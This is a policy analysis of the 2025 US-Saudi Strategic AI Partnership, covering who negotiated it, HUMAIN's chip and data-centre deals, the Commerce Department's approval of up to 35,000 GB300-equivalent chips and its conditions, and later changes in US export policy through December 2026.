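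The infrastructure aim of serving "global demand" means that Saudi data centres would sell computing to customers abroad. The remote access problem from the Riyadh talks would then be a security risk built into the business model. The joint statement contains nothing about vetting those customers.

The Saudi account goes furthest on skills because it includes joint research and knowledge transfer, which neither the State Department nor the White House mentioned. These would give Saudi institutions something they couldn't get just by buying hardware. The two sides may have understood the agreement differently, or the Saudi account may only reflect a more generous reading of "building national capabilities".

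On security, by contrast, the White House was more specific than the ministers' joint statement. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House AI adviser, told the Atlantic Council that national security officials would be watching the agreement's provisions on technology protection. There is some evidence that these exist. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Saudi and Emirati agreements both included terms against diverting sensitive technology to adversary nations, Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. The sources wouldn't describe the specific conditions on the chips.

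### Who negotiated it

Neither the official statements nor the press coverage of the signing names a negotiator on either side. The signatures are less useful for identifying the negotiators than those on the nuclear declaration, which the two energy ministers signed and which fell within their portfolios. The foreign ministers signed the AI agreement, but other officials had been discussing AI. Rubio and Prince Faisal may have negotiated parts of the agreement, but their signatures are not evidence that they did.

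Sacks has the best-documented connection among the Americans, because he discussed an AI partnership with Alswaha in May and again in October. He probably contributed to the agreement, but this record does not show that he led the talks. His meeting with Alswaha could have covered company projects or export policy rather than the text of an agreement.

In May, The New York Times named Sriram Krishnan as a negotiator of the Gulf deals, but he doesn't appear in the accounts of the October meetings or the November signing. Lutnick is linked to the partnership through his Commerce Department, which approved the chips. Hawkins reported that the approvals came under the broader bilateral agreements after months of negotiations, but she didn't name the negotiators. The department was therefore probably involved in at least the chip provisions.

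Jacob Helberg is a plausible candidate for negotiator because he was under secretary for economic affairs at the State Department, which issued the joint statement. The statement also calls the deal an "economic security partnership", and in December Helberg signed the declaration that launched Pax Silica, a US-led economic security initiative on AI supply chains. But he had only taken office in October, and his first recorded meeting with Alswaha was in January 2026, after the signing.

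### The company deals

HUMAIN and American technology companies announced several large projects around the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, agreed with HUMAIN to develop a network of data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of 500 megawatts. Musk praised HUMAIN in a statement and sat next to the crown prince at the forum, Middle East Eye reported. The Arab News list gives no capacity for the xAI partnership but separately lists a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia. These could well be the same data centre, since xAI would need chips from a supplier such as Nvidia. Counting both could therefore exaggerate the total.

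In May, Nvidia and HUMAIN had planned for several hundred thousand chips over five years. They now planned to deploy up to 600,000 units over three years, according to The Sun Daily's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* (2025). That is about 17 times the number of GB300 chips in the Commerce Department's approval. The comparison is rough, because the approval is expressed in computing power and the 600,000 units may include different products, but HUMAIN would clearly need many more approvals to carry out the plan in Saudi Arabia. Huang attended the forum.

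AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco joined HUMAIN in a data-centre project that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. Luma AI, an American company that makes video-generation models, became HUMAIN's partner in Project Halo, a planned 2-gigawatt computing cluster. Amazon Web Services agreed to expand its work with HUMAIN on the "AI Zone" they had announced in May, and Qualcomm and HUMAIN planned an AI engineering centre with support from Adobe. PIF signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore cloud services for the kingdom.

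The xAI, AMD–Cisco and Luma projects total 3.5 gigawatts at full size, more than the 3 gigawatts HUMAIN later targeted for all its suppliers by 2030. The projects may overlap or continue past 2030, but the difference suggests that the November figures were closer to upper limits than to construction plans.

As in May, HUMAIN, which Amin ran, was the Saudi party to nearly all these deals. Alswaha had met Su and Huang the month before, so the minister was in contact with two of HUMAIN's main suppliers while the government was seeking export approvals. This probably helped the Saudis coordinate, but it also makes the government's negotiations harder to separate from the company's.

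### Talks since the signing

Alswaha remained Washington's main public contact on AI after the partnership was signed. He and Helberg met in Riyadh on 13 January 2026 and discussed expanding cooperation in AI and advanced technology, according to Saudi Gazette's *Alswaha, senior US official discuss expanding AI partnership* (2026). The following week, MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Expanding Cooperation on AI Policy and Technological Innovation* (2026) reported that he met Sacks and Kratsios at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The ministry again named the topics discussed but gave no terms. These meetings show who managed the relationship in early 2026, but they are only indirect evidence of who negotiated the document in 2025.

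By September Alswaha was back in Silicon Valley for talks with OpenAI, Dell and venture capital firms (Al-Kinani, *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem*, 2026). In November 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia launched two education programmes (Arab News, *US and Saudi Arabia team up for new initiatives*, 2026). One is meant to help strong Saudi students enter American graduate courses in advanced technology, and the other to link universities in the two countries with each other and with industry. Both would fit the partnership's aim of building national capabilities, though they may not have grown out of it.

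Saudi Arabia seems less prominent in the wider US effort to organise its AI partners. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica agreement on protecting AI supply chains. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) names three Middle Eastern signatories: Israel, the UAE and Qatar.

Huang had resigned three days earlier, as Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported. *How Jensen Huang's exit could reshape the AI power game* (Cabral, 2026) cited analysts who said that he had cultivated relationships and that AI diplomacy might be trickier without him. For Saudi Arabia, his departure removed an executive who had attended the Riyadh and Washington forums and met Alswaha between them.

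## The export approval for HUMAIN and its conditions

### Amin's guarantees

Three weeks before the crown prince went to Washington, Tareq Amin said he was confident the United States would let HUMAIN buy advanced chips. He said his company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said in an interview at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

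The pledge addressed an objection that American officials had raised in the spring, when the Saudis suggested putting US chips in the same facilities as Huawei hardware. The head of the company that would receive the chips made the pledge publicly, so breaking it would be embarrassing. But a promise not to buy from Huawei is narrower than a promise to keep Chinese technology away from the chips, because it doesn't cover other Chinese suppliers, equipment that someone else owns in the same building, or Chinese customers.

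Amin's pledge does not bind the rest of the Saudi state, so HUMAIN could keep it while its owners went on doing business with Chinese AI firms. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published while the deals were still unfinished, Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a big-data platform in Riyadh. Aramco's venture capital arm had also joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu in 2024, and Aramco is now HUMAIN's second shareholder.

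Much less is known about the other guarantees. When the approval came, the Huawei pledge was the only HUMAIN promise that Bloomberg mentioned.

### The Commerce Department's decision

The approval became public on 19 November 2025. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported it at 22:50 GMT, about three hours after the joint statement on the Strategic AI Partnership. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, HUMAIN and the Emirati AI company G42 could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)".

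These were the first sales of advanced AI chips to HUMAIN that Washington had approved, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report carried by The Japan Times. Nvidia had therefore waited six months for permission to sell the 18,000 chips it announced in May, which would use up about half of the allotment.

"Up to" makes the figure a ceiling. HUMAIN still had to order and pay for the chips, and Nvidia had to deliver them. "Equivalent" means the limit is on computing power, so HUMAIN could presumably buy a different mix of chips, perhaps including some from AMD. The department did not publish a conversion rate.

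Amin wrote on LinkedIn that HUMAIN had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. "Full" can only refer to this allotment, because HUMAIN had announced plans for many more chips the same day. The following month, Al Majalla called the approval "preliminary", but the department's statement doesn't support that description.

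The department did not say who was responsible for the decision. Howard Lutnick headed the department and Jeffrey Kessler headed BIS, so the approval fell under their authority, but no public document shows that either man made the decision himself. Officials at State, Defense and Energy may also have reviewed the application, as the licensing process allows.

### Published, reported and promised conditions

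The official statement gives few details about the conditions. HUMAIN must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The department added that BIS "is engaging" with the companies about the requirements. The present tense suggests that some details were still unsettled when the department announced the approval.

Unnamed sources described to Hawkins terms against diversion in the agreement between the governments. These would be commitments by the Saudi state, separate from the licence conditions, which apply to the shipments themselves. Their account is plausible, since the two countries had spent months negotiating over China-related risks, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

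The Huawei pledge is a third kind of commitment, and it isn't clear whether BIS wrote it into the licence. If BIS did, buying Huawei equipment could bring penalties under export law. If it didn't, HUMAIN would mainly risk being refused another licence.

Al Majalla gave a fuller account of the talks but named no source. The negotiators discussed where HUMAIN would store the chips, who would have access to them, which network they would join and how Washington could oversee their operation. The chips' use would be limited to approved purposes. According to the magazine, Washington prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres, and Riyadh refused any arrangement that compromised its "technological sovereignty". Such a ban would be much broader than Amin's pledge, because it would cover every Chinese supplier and all equipment in the data centres. It would be an important condition if confirmed,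 but the same article gives a chip total that conflicts with the official one.

The public does not know which security standards HUMAIN must meet, what it must report, or how often. It is also unclear whether American inspectors can enter the data centres, whether HUMAIN must vet its cloud customers, and what would happen if it broke the rules. G42 named the compliance framework that would govern its chips, the "Regulated Technology Environment". HUMAIN named no equivalent, though its terms may have been just as strict.

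The model conditions that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed in May suggest what the undisclosed part could contain. They wanted large data centres to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on running AI systems securely and to meet the US government's standard for contractors handling unclassified data. Companies would have to report regularly on where their chips were, get American permission before passing them to anyone else, and cut financial and ownership ties to people and entities in China, Russia and other adversaries. The phrase "security and reporting requirements" could cover most of these conditions or very few.

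### The case for publishing the terms

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a January 2026 memo that the department should publish the requirements. He thought this would turn a "vague mandate" into a roadmap for chipmakers and data-centre operators, who need to know the rules before they make large investments. He also wanted a defined period between approval and delivery, because a chip is most valuable before the next generation comes out and a data centre earns nothing until its hardware arrives.

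Soliman's argument is mostly about investment, but publication would also let outsiders judge whether the conditions dealt with remote access or only with the theft of hardware. The department could publish the standards without revealing details that would help people defeat a particular site's security, so the risk to sites is a weak reason for keeping everything secret.

### The case for a small allotment

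Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that Washington's strongest enforcement tool is the threat to refuse future licences. AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer that wants to stay in business will need new licences to replace them. A small first allotment strengthens the threat because the buyer needs more chips sooner.

They considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. The approval is within that range and, at 2.5 H100s per chip, equals about 87,500 H100s. That is more than the AI diffusion rule's basic limit for a whole middle-tier country, but much less than the 320,000 that a single foreign company meeting strict security standards could have bought under the rule by 2027.

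Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accepted that tens of thousands of chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis. They noted that El Capitan, the American supercomputer that runs nuclear simulations, uses 44,000 AMD chips. But they thought restricting chips at this level was impractical, because so many people can already use clusters of that size remotely.

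Lawfare's article focuses more on what Washington should ask for in return. It suggests letting Saudi Arabia and the UAE keep their access to chips only if they limit investment in Chinese chip and AI companies and replace Chinese cloud services with American ones in some areas. These conditions would apply to the parts of the Saudi state that Amin's pledge doesn't cover.

Soliman's wish for predictability conflicts somewhat with a strategy that relies on the buyer being unsure of its next licence. Washington could reconcile the two by publishing the conditions but deciding on quantities one step at a time, so that HUMAIN would know what it had to do to get more chips. Washington would still have little leverage if its officials were unwilling to refuse a customer that was also promising large investments in the United States.

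### How much computing the approval allows

HUMAIN's plan of October 2026 makes it possible to estimate how far 35,000 chips would go. The company expects to put about 27,000 Nvidia chips into 84 megawatts of capacity:

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

This rate is higher than the chip's own power draw because it includes a share of the power for processors, networking and probably cooling. The table applies the same rate to HUMAIN's other announcements.

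| Project or permission | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 expansion | About 27,000 (announced) | Up to 84 MW (announced) |
| November 2025 approval | Up to 35,000 (announced) | About 109 MW |
| Amazon's "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 (announced) | About 470 MW |
| xAI data centre | About 160,000 | 500 MW (announced) |
| HUMAIN's three-year Nvidia plan | Up to 600,000 (announced) | About 1,870 MW |

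The approved chips would fill a little over a fifth of the xAI data centre. They are about 6% of the 600,000 chips that HUMAIN planned to deploy.

That percentage understates what Washington allowed, because HUMAIN intended some of the 600,000 for data centres in the United States, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Chips that stay in the country don't need an export licence. HUMAIN gave no split, but if half were for American sites, the approval would cover about 12% of the rest. HUMAIN also used a looser term than "chips", saying it planned to deploy up to 600,000 of Nvidia's "latest AI infrastructure technologies".

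The power figures are also rough, because the October plan mixes two generations of chips that use different amounts of power. Soliman's memo uses an estimate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the approved chips would need only 70 megawatts, and the xAI site could power 250,000. On either estimate, that site alone would need several times as many chips as the Commerce Department had approved for HUMAIN.

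Amazon's figure of 150,000 chips needs the most caution. The company later committed to deliver up to 50 megawatts in the zone by 2028, which would be enough for about 16,000 chips, roughly a tenth of that number. Amazon may also need its own licence for the chips, in which case they wouldn't count against HUMAIN's allotment.

### Deliveries and construction since the approval

The first shipment arrived within six weeks. Amin announced it on LinkedIn on 29 December 2025 and said his team would have everything running before the new year, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). He didn't say how many chips had arrived. His team expected to install them in three days, so there probably weren't many thousands, though Nvidia delivers some systems as complete racks, which are quicker to install.

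At least some Nvidia chips are now in use, since HUMAIN has opened its cloud service on Blackwell Ultra systems, the family that includes the GB300. AMD's chips are also serving customers in the kingdom. On 31 August 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported an expansion with those two companies and said Amazon's cloud project would be ready to launch by the end of the year. Neither the department nor HUMAIN has explained whether the AMD systems count towards the 35,000 "equivalent" chips or have a licence of their own.

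In October 2026 HUMAIN and Nvidia announced the 84-megawatt expansion. HUMAIN plans to start installing Blackwell Ultra chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 and Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The announcement gave no contract value. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts. That should make the project easier for Washington to accept, because the main user would be subject to US law.

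HUMAIN will probably need another licence before it finishes the expansion, unless it has one already. The 27,000 chips probably exceed what remains of the approval, because HUMAIN has already received some chips and a Vera Rubin chip, being more powerful, should count as more than one GB300. No second approval appears to be public, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since US law generally keeps individual licensing decisions confidential.

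Licences may not have been HUMAIN's only constraint, since it might not have had enough data-centre space to use a much larger licence in 2025. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies had only just begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October HUMAIN was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, at an estimated $1 billion. Each 100 megawatts would hold about 32,000 chips at the October rate, nearly the whole allotment.

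### Changes in American policy

HUMAIN and G42 received the same allotment in November 2025, but Washington has since treated their countries differently. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, receive advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran and its trade with and investment in the United States. The change did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN's suppliers still have to apply for licences.

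The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after HUMAIN's approval, confirmed this. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored the earlier licence requirements for the country groups that cover Saudi Arabia. It also defined the "significant" computing that requires a licence, when provided to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, as more than 12 million points of total processing performance.

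That is a low threshold for a company of HUMAIN's size. It equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 GB200-class chips, so HUMAIN would cross it by renting less than 1% of its approved chips to Chinese companies. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. HUMAIN has not said whether any of its customers are Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS still issues the licences, but HUMAIN's prospects may now depend more on officials outside the Commerce Department than they did in 2025.

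Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 is less likely to affect chips that HUMAIN has already arranged to buy. In *Does the Nvidia turmoil spell trouble for the Gulf's AI ambitions?*, Soliman told Hancock (2026) that the HUMAIN and G42 deals rest on agreements between governments but would lose some momentum without Huang, their main driver. Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to pay more attention to compliance and make fewer grand announcements. Hancock thought Gulf governments were more immediately worried that the upheaval would slow Washington's export approvals.

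Congress is also close to acting. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. As of 4 December the bills were not yet law.

The Chip Security Act matters most to HUMAIN. It would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by location or inventory checks. That would make part of what may now be a private licence condition a public legal requirement. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for some other sales, though it is unclear whether these include sales to Saudi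 Arabia. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines and would have little direct effect on HUMAIN.

Ahead of the vote, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. HUMAIN sells cloud computing on Nvidia chips, so the requirement probably applies to it.
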